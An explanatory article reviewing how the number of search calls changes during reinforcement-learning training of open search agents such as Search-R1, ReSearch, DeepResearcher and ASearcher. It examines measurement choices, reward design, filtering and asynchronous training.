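# How the number of searches changes while open search agents are trained with reinforcement learning

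## What is counted when a search agent is trained, and how?

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by querying a search engine, reading the results, and then searching again or answering. Since early 2025, several research groups that publish their methods have trained such agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a program scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Usually nobody tells the model how often to search, but the number of searches per question still changes during training. Many groups plot this number alongside accuracy, the number of web pages opened, and the amount of text produced.

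Curves from different groups often show different things. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared several training methods under matched conditions because published results were so hard to compare. Groups choose their own document collection, tool interface and permitted actions, and the field has no common standard for these or for how searches are counted.

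### One episode

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that many later groups adopted with small changes. The prompt asks the model to reason inside one pair of tags, put a query inside a second pair whenever it lacks knowledge, and put its final answer inside a third. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it closes a query tag, the surrounding software stops it, runs the query against a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2018, inserts the three best-matching passages between a fourth pair of tags, and lets the model continue from the longer text. An episode, which other authors call a rollout or trajectory, is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer.

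In one episode that Jin and colleagues print, the model must say in what city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance "Curious" was born. To identify the singer, the model searches for information on the fragrance and gets a passage naming Britney Spears. It then searches for her birthplace and gets a passage giving McComb, Mississippi. Although it now has what it needs, it runs a third search, for the location of McComb, before answering correctly. Jin and colleagues read the third search as the model verifying its own conclusion, but it could equally be called a wasted query. A model they trained without a search tool identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston.

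Some attempts to act fail. If the model's output contains neither a well-formed query nor a well-formed answer, the software inserts a line saying that the action was not correct, and the model tries again. The failed attempt uses up one of the actions that the episode allows, of which there are four. In the published pseudocode the answer takes one as well, so the fragrance episode, with three searches and an answer, is as long as an answered episode can get. (The prompt, incidentally, tells the model that it can search as many times as it wants.)

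### One training step

In each training step, the software runs a batch of episodes, scores them and updates the weights. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which trains on the live web instead of a stored collection, draws 256 questions per step and runs 16 episodes on each, for a total of 4,096 episodes per update. Jin and colleagues use a batch of 512 and train for 500 steps.

The score is an outcome reward, which depends on the final answer and ignores the steps taken to reach it. In Search-R1 it is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. The fragrance episode earns 1, and would have earned 1 with two searches, or with no searches and a lucky guess. This reward can therefore affect searching only through the answers. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, and 0.1 to an answer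 that shares none but follows the format. Zheng and colleagues also score by shared words, and subtract a full point for bad formatting.

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains its model in two stages. The first, which is short, ignores whether the answer is right and gives a reward of 0.5 for correct format and 0.5 for searching at least once. The search reward is the same for one search as for the maximum of eight, so it teaches the model to search but not to search often. The second stage drops the search reward and scores answers.

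To turn scores into an update, the algorithm compares each episode with what one could have expected on that question. The difference is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens of an episode more probable, a negative one less. PPO (proximal policy optimization) takes its expectation from a second learned model, which reads the episode so far and estimates the eventual reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the second model. It runs several episodes on the same question and uses their average:

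advantage = (reward of the episode − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes five attempts at a question and gets two right. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.49, so each correct episode gets an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. Every token the model wrote in an episode gets that episode's advantage, whether it belongs to a useful query or a pointless one. If all five attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

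An episode also contains passages retrieved from Wikipedia, which the model did not write. A naive update would raise or lower the probability of those passages too. Jin and colleagues therefore mask retrieved tokens out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The model still reads the passages, but only the tokens it generated are used in the update. Their 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.431 on seven question-answering benchmarks with masking and 0.343 without it. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.303 and 0.262. The other three groups also mask retrieved text.

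Because of masking, an episode's length can be measured in two ways, by counting only the text that the model is trained on or by counting all the text in its context. Researchers have labeled both measures "response length" in their plots.

### Searches, calls, turns and pages

| Quantity | What counts as one | In the fragrance episode |
|---|---|---|
| Search call | One query sent to a search engine or a stored collection | 3 |
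| Valid search call | An attempted search that the software could read and run | 3 |
| Tool call | Any use of an outside tool: a search, a page visit, a code run | 3 |
| Turn | One stretch of model output followed by a tool's reply | 3 |
| Page visit | Opening the full text of a web page | 0 |
| Response length | One token, either generated only or generated and retrieved | Depends on the definition |

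The first four numbers match here because search is the only tool, each turn contains one query, and the model made no formatting errors. If any of these conditions fails, the four numbers no longer all match.

Formatting errors matter most at the start of training. The rising curve in *Search-R1* shows valid searches. If a model attempts two searches per episode but gets the tags wrong half the time, it makes one valid search per episode. Once it learns the tags, it makes two, although it attempts no more searches than before. Better formatting could explain some of the early rise in such a curve, particularly for a base model, which has had no earlier training in following instructions.

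The number of tool calls can differ from the number of queries when one call can contain several queries. In the system of Zheng and colleagues, each call to the search tool takes a list of queries, and each call to the browsing tool takes a list of addresses. An agent that sends three queries at once and then asks for two pages has made two tool calls over two turns, but three searches and up to two page visits. It may visit fewer than two pages because a separate reading agent goes through them in order and can stop before the last. The group labels its curve "turns" but describes it in the text as tool calls, and the two counts are equal only if each turn contains one call.

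*Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can send up to three queries per turn. On questions that compare several independent things, such as which of four rulers came to the throne youngest, the agent took fewer turns but sent more queries in each than on questions where each fact leads to the next. Counting turns would therefore make comparisons seem to need less searching, but counting queries would narrow the gap and might close it.

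*Beyond Ten Turns* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) plots generated tokens, search queries and page visits as three separate curves for its system, ASearcher. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model made more and more searches but never learned to browse web pages properly, whereas the 14-billion-parameter model learned to do so late in the run. A single curve of tool calls would have risen for both models and hidden this difference.

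Papers also use different units to limit an episode. Jin and colleagues allow four actions, Song and colleagues eight retrievals, Zheng and colleagues ten tool calls, and Gao and colleagues 32 or 128 turns, depending on the model.

### Length with and without the retrieved text

Chen and colleagues define response length as the number of tokens in the model's output, excluding retrieval results. Jin and colleagues also count the tokens in retrieved passages, and they attribute the later growth of their length curve to those passages.

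In an invented but realistic example, the model writes 100 tokens at a time and each search returns 450 tokens (Search-R1 caps retrieved content at 500). An episode with one search has two stretches of model text, one ending in the query and one in the answer, so it contains 200 generated tokens and 450 retrieved ones, 650 in total. An episode with three searches has four stretches, so it contains 400 generated tokens and 1,350 retrieved ones, 1,750 in total. Going from one search to three therefore doubles the length if only generated tokens are counted, but multiplies it by 2.7 if retrieved tokens are included.

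Suppose the model also becomes terser during training and writes 50 tokens at a time. With three searches it generates 200 tokens, the same as it did before with one search, but the total length is now 1,550 tokens. The number of searches has tripled and the total length has more than doubled, while the generated length hasn't changed. If the model wrote slightly less each time, the generated length would fall while the number of searches rose, which is roughly what happened early in the 32-billion-parameter runs of Chen and colleagues.

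Response length can also grow while the number of tool calls falls. In *SearchArt* (2026), which trains an agent for long searches, the mean number of tool calls drops sharply early in training and then settles. Response length grows at first, then shrinks and settles. A reader who saw only the length curve would wrongly conclude that the agent was searching more in the early phase.

### Which episodes enter the average

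Most groups plot a mean over episodes, but some headline figures are maxima. Gao and colleagues report that their largest agent, built on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model QwQ, reached a maximum of around 40 tool calls at training step 200, with peaks of up to 70. In the same run, the longest episodes produced up to a hundred times as many tokens as the short ones, so the maximum is a poor guide to the typical episode. If 99 episodes make five calls each and one makes 70, the mean is 5.65. A gap between one system's maximum and another's mean therefore reflects the choice of statistic more than a difference between the agents.

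The number of searches also depends on which questions the agent is answering. Counts logged during training come from the current batch of questions, which changes at every step. On a fixed set of questions, any lasting change in the count has to come from the agent or its tools. Chen and colleagues count searches in the training episodes, but every ten steps they also measure reward on the same 100 held-out questions.

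Zhao and colleagues report search counts for fully trained agents on fixed test questions. Under a cap of four tool-call turns, agents built on the model Qwen3-8B averaged between 1.62 and 2.99 search turns, depending on the training method. The choice of questions affected the average mainly for the agent trained with a plain outcome reward, which took 1.72 search turns on the test questions and 2.00 on another 2,000 questions from the pool that supplied the training data. For the other three methods, the two averages differed by 0.05 or less.

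Another option is to count tool calls only on questions the agent answers correctly. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a paper on a medical search agent, reports this average before and after reinforcement learning. It fell from about 28 to 24 on one version of BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and from about 40 to 37 on another. Response length also fell steadily during training, which is consistent with this drop, and the agent probably did come to need fewer calls. But it also answered more questions correctly after training, so the two averages cover different sets of questions, and both leave out episodes in which the agent reaches its limit and fails.

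Filtering is the least visible choice. Under GRPO, a question on which all episodes score the same adds nothing to the update, yet running those episodes takes as much compute as running any others. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe developed on mathematics problems, discards such questions and samples new ones until the batch holds only questions with mixed results. Gao and colleagues filter the same way when training search agents.

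How often a question drops out depends on the model's chance *p* of answering it correctly. Coelho and colleagues give the probability that *K* independent episodes all agree as *p*^*K* + (1 − *p*)^*K*. They use four episodes per question, so a question that the model gets right half the time drops out 12.5% of the time, and one that it gets right 90% of the time drops out 66% of the time.

As the model improves, it answers more questions correctly on every attempt. The share of these all-correct questions kept rising during training in *DAPO*. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) fits a formula to that curve and concludes that the share of discarded questions levels off below one, because some questions continue to get both right and wrong answers. In the search runs of Coelho and colleagues, all-correct questions grew to about 35% of those sampled for a 1.7-billion-parameter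 model and nearly 50% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

For example, a training set might be half easy and half hard questions, and a model might always make one search on an easy question and three on a hard one. While the model answers both kinds correctly half the time, the filter removes both at the same rate, and the mean is 2.0 searches. Later, the model answers easy questions correctly 90% of the time and hard ones still half the time. The filter now removes about two thirds of the easy questions but only an eighth of the hard ones, so the mean over the remaining questions rises by a fifth to 2.4, although the model makes as many searches on each question as before. The filter produces this difference even without learning. If the weights are frozen at that later point, the same episodes average 2.0 searches before the filter and 2.4 after it.

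The example assumes that questions the model has mastered also take few searches. This was broadly true in the data of Coelho and colleagues. The source of questions with the shortest episodes also had a high share of all-correct questions, while the chained questions, which had longer episodes, were concentrated among the all-wrong ones. Their method removes a question once it has contributed to an update and returns discarded questions to the pool for another try. The sampled questions therefore grew harder as training went on, a shift that they say "reflects pool composition rather than policy degradation".

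Plain GRPO avoids the problem because uniform groups stay in the batch and still count in the average. If researchers filter out these groups, readers need to know whether they counted searches before or after filtering. Plotting a separate curve for each type of question also helps. Zheng and colleagues plot one for each number of hops (facts the model must connect to answer a question), so a shift in the mix from two-hop to four-hop questions can't be mistaken for a change in how much the agent searches.

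## How did search counts change in the first runs, on Wikipedia questions?

The first groups to publish search counts from training had their agents answer questions by searching a stored copy of Wikipedia. Most of the answers were names, dates and places. The number of searches rose during training, but by less than one per episode in the only plot with a readable scale. In two of the systems, the designers encouraged more searching, one group through the reward and the other through the prompt.

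Search-R1, R1-Searcher and ReSearch all appeared in March 2025. *KunLunBaizeRAG* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed in June with a similar but larger system. In October, *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (Zhao, Yu and Xu, 2025) introduced ExpandSearch, which builds on the Search-R1 code.

| System | Starting models (billions of parameters) | Training questions | Limit per episode | Reward |
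|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (Jin and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 (3, 7, 14) | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | 4 actions, including the answer | Exact match |
| R1-Searcher (Song and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 (7), Llama-3.1 (8) | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 8 retrievals | First format and searching, then words shared with the reference answer |
| ReSearch (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 (7, 32) | MuSiQue | None stated | Shared words, or 0.1 for format alone |
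| KunLunBaizeRAG (Li and colleagues) | Baize (7, 32) | Own mix of 600,000 examples | 8 retrievals | Format, length and accuracy |
| ExpandSearch (Zhao, Yu and Xu) | Qwen2.5 (3, 7) | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | A turn limit of unstated size | Exact match, plus 0.2 for format |

The number of useful searches depends on the question. Natural Questions contains questions from real users, most of which can be answered with a single fact. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA contain multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several documents, usually two. MuSiQue questions are chains of two to four single-fact questions, in which each step after the first needs the previous answer. An agent that finds one fact per search would therefore need about one search on Natural Questions, two on HotpotQA and up to four on MuSiQue.

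All five systems use a retriever, a model that turns the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers lie closest to the query's. Four of the groups use versions of a retriever called E5, and Song and colleagues use a similar one called BGE. Jin and colleagues return three passages per query, Chen and colleagues five, and Zhao, Yu and Xu ten. When the collection and the retriever stay fixed, the same query brings back the same passages at the start of training and at the end. A change in the count must then come from the model or from the questions in the batch, and not from a search engine that got better or worse. (KunLunBaizeRAG is the exception, because it can also search the web.)

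### How far the counts rose

Jin and colleagues plot valid searches per episode for one run, which trains the 7-billion-parameter base model with PPO. The vertical axis is marked from 1.4 to 2.0. If the curve fills that range, training added about 0.6 searches per episode.

The same axis implies that the model averaged more than one valid search per episode before any training, so the instructions in the prompt were apparently enough to make this model search. But a mean of 1.4 could come from a model that usually searches once and sometimes twice, or from one that makes no search in half its episodes and nearly three in the other half. Some of the later rise may also come from better formatting, since the count includes only valid searches.

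The trained agent averaged two searches per question, out of a maximum of three. If each fact took one search, a Natural Questions question would need one search and a HotpotQA question two, so an equal mix would average 1.5. The agent apparently searched somewhat more than once per fact.

The printed episodes suggest where the additional searches come from. In the fragrance episode, the agent's third search looked up a town it had already identified, which added nothing the answer needed. Another episode asks what profession Chris Jericho, a wrestler, and Gary Barlow, a singer, have in common. The agent first put both names into one query. The printed result is about Jericho, and the agent then searched for Barlow's profession alone. That search filled a gap, but it adds one to the count just as the unneeded search in the fragrance episode does.

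The plot ends at step 200, although the standard run lasts 500 steps. Jin and colleagues show the reward over the longer period, and it eventually collapses under GRPO but not under PPO. The number of searches after step 200 is unknown.

Chen and colleagues gave their agents more reason to search by training them on MuSiQue, where every question needs at least two facts, and they state no limit on the number of searches. They trained base and instruction-tuned models at two sizes, and the average number of searches grew throughout training in all four. Two passes through the 19,938 training questions, at 256 questions per step, come to about 156 steps per run. Jin and colleagues describe a plateau in response length, but Chen and colleagues report no levelling off in either length or searches.

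The harder questions probably contributed to this, but comparing the two papers cannot isolate the effect of the questions, because the two groups also used different rewards, prompts, training algorithms and numbers of passages per query.

One episode from the training of the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model suggests how finding a chain of facts can take more searches than the chain has links. The question names a politician, Martín Ramírez Pech, and asks who won the 2018 presidential election in his party's country. The model searched for his name and got passages about a different Martín Ramírez. It wrote that it had made a mistake, added "political party" to the query, and got passages about Mexican politics. A third search, for the 2018 Mexican election, produced the answer, Andrés Manuel López Obrador.

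Chen and colleagues present this as self-correction that nobody had designed into the prompt or the reward. The model did respond to the failure of the first of its three searches with a better query. It then concluded that Pech belonged to Mexico's Labor Party, but any other Mexican party would have led to the same final answer, so a mistake about the party would not have changed the outcome reward.

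Zhao, Yu and Xu report the smoothest training curves. Reward, response length and search frequency all rise together, without the early fall in length that Jin and colleagues saw or a late collapse. Their agent trains on the same two question sets as Search-R1, also with PPO and for the same planned 500 steps. But it searches differently, which makes the search curve harder to interpret.

### Growth that the designers asked for

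The first stage of R1-Searcher, which uses only 350 questions, rewards correct format and searching, regardless of the answer. An episode with correct format scores 0.5 with no search and 1 with one search. When only some attempts contain a search, training reinforces those attempts. Once every episode contains a search, this effect disappears.

Even so, a reward for one search can raise the average considerably. Suppose a model initially searches once in 40% of its episodes and not at all in the rest, for an average of 0.4. After the first stage, it searches once in every episode, and the average is 1.0. This increase of 0.6 is about as large as the one in the entire plot of Jin and colleagues, yet the model has learned nothing about whether searching helps it answer. Early growth of this kind is not spontaneous, because Song and colleagues rewarded the model for searching.

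An outcome reward can only reinforce searching if the model sometimes searches and the results sometimes help. A model that rarely calls the tool produces few such episodes, so it learns slowly or not at all. The first stage ensures that the second has such episodes to learn from.

The second stage, on 8,148 questions, rewards the answer instead and subtracts 2 points for broken format. The model could stop searching without any direct penalty, so if it keeps searching or searches more, the cause must be searching's effect on the answers or behavior left over from the first stage. An increase in searches during the second stage is therefore better evidence that answer rewards encourage searching, although the number of searches also depends on the group's choice of reward formula, algorithm and questions.

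The prompts in Search-R1 and ReSearch introduce the search tool, explain when to use it and show the tags, so the models did not come up with searching entirely on their own. Neither group rewarded the act of searching itself, but the reward they used could still make searches more or less frequent.

ExpandSearch goes further by prompting the model to write several variants of each query, such as paraphrases and sub-questions, and to separate them so that the software can run them in parallel. In one printed example, the agent made six search calls in two search actions. The question was who formed the South Korean boy group whose debut album was *2014 S/S*. The agent first sent three differently worded queries about the album and learned that the group was WINNER. It then sent three more about who had formed WINNER and got YG Entertainment.

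Zhao, Yu and Xu write that the model learned "autonomously" to search more often, as a strategy for better answers. They do not say whether their search frequency counts actions or individual queries. If it counts actions, the claim is reasonable, since the model was neither told to take additional rounds nor directly rewarded for them. If it counts queries, some of the growth may come from the model getting better at following an instruction it received at the start. For example, a model that went from one query per action to three would triple its query count without taking any additional rounds.

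### Why episodes first got shorter

In Search-R1, response length changes differently from the number of searches. Over roughly the first 100 steps, length falls sharply while the reward increases slightly. Both then rise, and length levels off. The length axis is marked from 900 to 1,150 tokens, so length varies by around a quarter at most.

Jin and colleagues attribute the fall to the base model learning to drop filler words and adapting to the task. A base model has learned to continue text, and internet text seldom stops after a short answer, so the model may restate the question, ramble, or keep writing longer than it needs to. The reward has no length penalty, but extra words can still make an episode less likely to earn it. The software allows 500 tokens per response, and a model that has not closed its query or answer tag by then may waste the action. An answer with extra words inside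 the tags also fails to match the reference exactly. Episodes with less padding would then earn the reward more often, and training would make them more likely. This could plausibly explain how an answer-only reward leads to shorter text, but Jin and colleagues did not test it.

The search curve gives their account some support, because the number of valid searches grew over training. Response length here includes retrieved passages, so fewer searches would also shorten responses. Unless searches dipped in the same early steps, the drop in length must have come mostly from the model's own writing.

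After step 100, however, retrieved text alone could account for all of the growth in response length, even if the model wrote no more than before. Each search adds up to 500 tokens of retrieved text, so an increase of 0.6 searches per episode can add up to 300 tokens, which is more than the whole marked range of the length axis. Jin and colleagues also attribute the longer responses to the retrieved passages. The growth in length therefore largely reflects the growth in searches, and is not evidence that the model had begun to reason at greater length.

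If filler explains the early fall, the fall should appear mainly in base models, because instruction-tuned models have already learned to answer and stop. Jin and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models start with higher rewards and learn faster, though both types end with similar training rewards. Chen and colleagues plot length for both types, and their results do not fit this expectation about filler well. They report an initial fall for the 32-billion-parameter models, including the instruction-tuned one, but none for the 7-billion-parameter models, even though they count only generated tokens, which should make a loss of filler especially easy to see. One of the 7-billion-parameter models is Qwen2.5-7B base, which Jin and colleagues also started from.

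So with this base model, the number of searches does not always fall early in training. The prompt may be one reason for the difference. Chen and colleagues show the model a worked pattern of reasoning, searching and answering, and give a small reward for format, so their models may have needed less time to adapt to the task.

Chen and colleagues suggest a different cause for the early fall in length in their own runs. In the 32-billion-parameter models, length decreases over the first 20 steps and begins to increase again after about step 60. They think these models know more to begin with, and so write out what they remember at length instead of searching. With some guidance from the reward, the models search more and rely less on recalled facts, which shortens their text. Later, as the number of searches keeps growing, the generated text gets longer again because each additional search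 adds a query and some reasoning about the results.

The growth in searches and the difference between the two model sizes are both consistent with this, since larger models tend to remember more facts. However, the reward also rises sharply during the same 20 steps in all the runs, and much of that early gain could come from learning the answer format. A larger model might simply drop unnecessary text faster. Telling the explanations apart would require reading early episodes to check whether the text that disappears is recalled facts or padding.

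### How independent is KunLunBaizeRAG?

Li and colleagues use a different family of models from *ReSearch*, but they report the same observations in the same order and almost the same words, down to the step numbers, so their paper may not independently confirm its results. They report that the number of searches increases consistently throughout training, and that response length generally increases too. Their instruction-tuned models write more than their base models. Their 32-billion-parameter model produces shorter responses over the first 20 steps and longer ones after around step 60, which they attribute to its "more inherent knowledge".

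Such close agreement would be surprising even if both groups had described their curves in their own words, because their training procedures differ so much. Li and colleagues begin with supervised training on example episodes, partly drawn from ReSearch data, while Chen and colleagues use no supervised training. Li and colleagues also train with DAPO instead of GRPO, reward length as well as accuracy, give the model background passages before it starts to think, and filter out repetitive answers. Any of these differences could change when length reverses direction. Supervised training in particular should teach a model to search before reinforcement learning starts, which would make the early shift from memory to search smaller.

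Both papers also report the same average accuracy gains for their 32-billion-parameter models over the same four benchmarks, 14.82% in exact match and 15.46% in the score from a judging model. In Li and colleagues' results table, however, the gain in exact match over the best competing method on each benchmark averages about 2.2 points. For IRCoT, an older prompting method that alternates reasoning and retrieval, six of their eight scores at the 7-billion-parameter size are exactly 1.00 lower than those in *ReSearch*, although the underlying models are supposed to be different.

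None of this shows how the overlap came about. But a second set of curves is useful only to the extent that it could have differed from the first, and there is little sign that this one could have. KunLunBaizeRAG therefore adds very little to the evidence that search counts rise, and nothing reliable about when the dip in length occurs.

### Whether the extra searches paid off

All the groups report that accuracy improved along with searching. With Search-R1, the 7-billion-parameter base model had an average exact-match score of 0.431, compared with 0.276 after similar training without a search tool. The headline gain of 24% is relative to the best competing method, which fine-tunes the model on its own successful search episodes and scored 0.348.

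Comparing Search-R1 with plain retrieval is more informative about the number of searches. In plain retrieval, the software searches once, using the question itself, and gives the results to an untrained model. Search-R1 beat this by an average of 0.083 on the three benchmarks of mostly single-fact questions, and by 0.161 on the four multi-hop ones. We would expect a larger gain on multi-hop questions if the ability to search again was useful, but the result doesn't prove that it was, because training may also have improved how Search-R1 read passages and phrased answers.

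The 3-billion-parameter base model shows the reverse pattern, gaining 0.050 over plain retrieval on the single-fact benchmarks but only about 0.02 on the multi-hop ones. We would expect this result if the agent had learned to use one search well but got little from a second. The instruction-tuned model of the same size gained about 0.10 on multi-hop questions. Jin and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at learning to search, but at this small size it evidently also matters whether training starts from the base or the instruction-tuned version.

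How useful a search is also depends on what it returns. Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model with one, three or five passages per query, and the final average scores were 0.375, 0.431 and 0.400. With five passages, the reward rose fastest at first but later declined and became less stable. They suspect that one passage often misses the needed fact, while five include so much irrelevant text that the model may learn not to rely on the results. If they are right, a poor retriever could keep the number of searches low even on questions that need several.

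Zhao, Yu and Xu offer the best chance to separate additional queries from other improvements. In ExpandSearch the agent never sees the retrieved passages. A separate model, whose weights stay fixed, reads them and returns a short answer to the queries. The group compared versions of the system with the total number of retrieved passages held equal to that of Search-R1:

| Version | Average exact match |
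|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.332 |
| Search-R1 with the new prompt and the separate reader, but no training to use them | 0.330 |
| Agent trained to write several queries, without the separate reader | 0.364 |
| Full ExpandSearch | 0.446 |

Asking for more queries did not help an agent that had not trained with them. Training the agent to write several queries added 0.032, and using a separate model to read the search results added another 0.082. Zhao, Yu and Xu interpret the joint rise in searches, length and reward as a strategy in which more searches yield more evidence and so "more detailed and accurate responses". The reward cannot have encouraged more detailed final answers, since it requires an exact match with the reference answer. More evidence may well have helped, but most of the advantage over Search-R1 came from adding the separate reader.

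## Did counts climb further with live web search or higher turn limits?

A Search-R1 agent can search at most three times before answering, and only in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Two later projects loosened these restrictions. In April 2025, Zheng and colleagues trained DeepResearcher on the live web and allowed ten tool calls per episode. In August 2025, Gao and colleagues released ASearcher, whose largest agent could take 128 turns. Search counts rose in both projects, and in ASearcher they far exceeded the earlier limits. Most of that increase seems to come from combining a high limit with hard questions, and there is little evidence that the live web contributed.

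### DeepResearcher on the live web

DeepResearcher starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. Each query returns about ten results with a title, web address and short snippet. To get more than the snippet, the agent can request to open the page, and a separate reading agent then returns what is relevant to the question.

This makes tool calls hard to compare with the searches in Search-R1, where each search returns whole passages and can supply a fact by itself. In DeepResearcher, finding a fact that is missing from the snippets takes two calls, a search and a page visit. A question that requires four such facts could therefore use eight of the ten allowed calls even if every query worked the first time.

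The live web also causes practical problems that a stored collection does not. With 4,096 episodes per training step, thousands of requests can go out at once, so Zheng and colleagues spread them over 50 servers. Search providers limit the number of requests per second, and some websites respond to automated visitors with irrelevant text or nothing at all. The software retries failed requests and saves search results, so repeating a query within a set period, such as seven days, returns the same results.

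These problems can also affect the curves, because the live web, unlike a fixed collection, can change during a run. An agent that gets a useless page may search again, so if more websites began blocking visitors halfway through a run, the search count could rise without any change in the model. Saving results reduces this variation, particularly among the 16 attempts at the same question, many of which probably begin with the same query.

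Zheng and colleagues trained on 80,000 questions. Three quarters were multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the rest were single-fact questions. To keep the model from relying on memory, they had it answer each candidate question ten times without searching before training, and dropped the question if any response contained the right answer. The filter probably also increased the number of searches, because the model would rarely score well on the remaining questions without searching.

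During training, the agent's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.375 to about 0.55. The number of tool calls rose for questions of every difficulty, from one hop to four, but after step 34 it kept rising only for four-hop questions. By that step, the agent had worked on 8,704 questions, about 11% of the training set.

Zheng and colleagues think the count kept rising on the hardest questions because the model was still learning to retrieve more information for them. This is plausible, since an agent that still misses one fact in four can gain more from another call than one that already reliably finds the single fact it needs. The limit of ten calls probably didn't cause the levelling off on easier questions, because it should have limited calls on four-hop questions first.

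Response length kept rising for all four groups, even on questions with one to three hops, where the number of tool calls had stopped growing. Zheng and colleagues attribute the additional text to double-checking, refinement and planning. In one episode they show, the agent finds the correct answer with its first tool call and then makes further calls to verify it.

However, such checking would raise the number of calls as well as the length, so it can't be the whole explanation after step 34. The model may also have reasoned more between calls, put more queries into each call, which the search tool permits, or requested more pages at once. In either of the last two cases, the agent would still have been gathering more information on the easier questions, but the curve of tool calls would not show it.

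### How ASearcher makes long episodes affordable

Gao and colleagues argue that agents never learn long search strategies if a low turn limit keeps them from trying any. A higher limit would let agents try them, but it slows the usual way of training, because a few very long episodes hold up all the others. Gao and colleagues also found that their trained agent scored higher when they forced it to take more turns.

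Suppose a batch contains 64 episodes, of which 63 take five minutes and one takes an hour. If the weights can only be updated when the whole batch is finished, the hardware that ran the 63 short episodes sits idle for 55 minutes. With one hardware slot per episode, the slots are busy for 375 of the 3,840 available minutes, or about 10% of the time. Some systems save time by generating the next batch while the model trains on the current one, but each batch still takes as long as its slowest episode.

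ASearcher uses what Gao and colleagues call fully asynchronous training, which removes the waiting in two places. First, each episode runs independently and sends its own requests to the model and the tools, so an episode that is waiting for a web page doesn't delay the others. Second, the software updates the weights as soon as enough episodes have finished to fill a batch. The hour-long episode carries on and joins a later batch. In the example, new episodes would start in the 63 free slots after five minutes, and the hardware would stay almost fully occupied.

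With this method, a count plotted against training steps lags somewhat behind the current model when episodes are getting longer. An episode that runs through several updates is generated by several versions of the model, and its first searches may come from weights that are many steps old. Long episodes also enter a batch later than short ones started at the same time. The lag affects when the curve rises more than how high it ends up, because the long episodes eventually enter the average.

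Other groups have adopted similar systems. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes episodes that often reach 128,000 tokens, and its software sends all the requests of one episode to the same copy of the model to reuse the processing of earlier text. The system in *FALCA* (2026) also lets episodes proceed independently, but gives each one a time limit. This limit also caps searching, since an agent that opens several slow pages may run out of time well before it runs out of turns.

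### Six searches on stored Wikipedia

Gao and colleagues set a limit of 32 turns for the two smaller ASearcher agents, which start from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The number of search queries per episode grew to about six, which is three times the average in Search-R1 and twice the maximum possible in a Search-R1 episode that ended with an answer.

ASearcher can use the live web, but the agents in these plots trained on a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2018, as Search-R1 did, so the rise to six queries happened without live search. An average of six is also below DeepResearcher's limit of ten calls, although individual episodes may well have exceeded that limit.

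Compared with the earlier systems, the training questions differ more than the documents do. Gao and colleagues began with 304,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They trained a model on all of them and had it attempt each question 16 times. They then removed the questions it never got right, got right at least half the time, or could answer with at most one search. About 16,000 were left. The last rule selects for questions that take several searches, so agents trained on the remaining ones have more reason to search repeatedly.

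The project's other questions come from a program that makes simple questions harder. One of them starts as "When was Michael P. Hein born?", which a single search can answer. The program first replaces the name with facts about Hein, a county executive in New York State who allowed the Catskill Mountain Railroad to keep running between two towns. It then blurs one of the facts, so that the railroad becomes "a historic mountain railway". To answer the new question, an agent has to identify the railway or the county, find out who held the office at the time, and then look up his date of birth. On average, the program added facts 4.27 times and blurred them 2.10 times for each of the 25,624 finished questions.

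Of these two agents, only the larger one learned to open web pages properly, and it did so late in its run. Gao and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lacks the capacity to learn to summarise long pages through reinforcement learning without supervised examples first. In ASearcher, the agent writes these summaries itself, and training adjusts them along with the rest of its output. An agent that summarises badly gets little out of opening a page, so training doesn't reward it for opening more.

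Gao and colleagues do not test this hypothesis. It fits with ExpandSearch, where most of the improvement over Search-R1 came from having a separate model do the reading, and with DeepResearcher, whose 7-billion-parameter agent opens web pages but leaves the reading to another agent. One could test it by training the smaller ASearcher model with a separate reader and checking whether page visits rise. Chance is also a possible explanation, since only one run is plotted per model size.

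### The largest agent, in two versions of the paper

The third ASearcher agent starts from QwQ-32B, a model that had already been trained to reason at length before answering. It searches the live web, and its limit is 128 turns. Different versions of the paper by Gao and colleagues give very different figures for this agent:

| | Version 3 | Version 4 (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls in the longest episodes | About 40 by step 200, with peaks near 70 | More than 100 |
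| Tokens generated in the longest episodes | More than 150,000 | More than 400,000 |
| Scores of the final agent on GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch | 52.8 and 42.1 | 58.7 and 51.1 |

(GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch are benchmarks of difficult questions that require tools. The scores are percentages, averaged over four attempts.)

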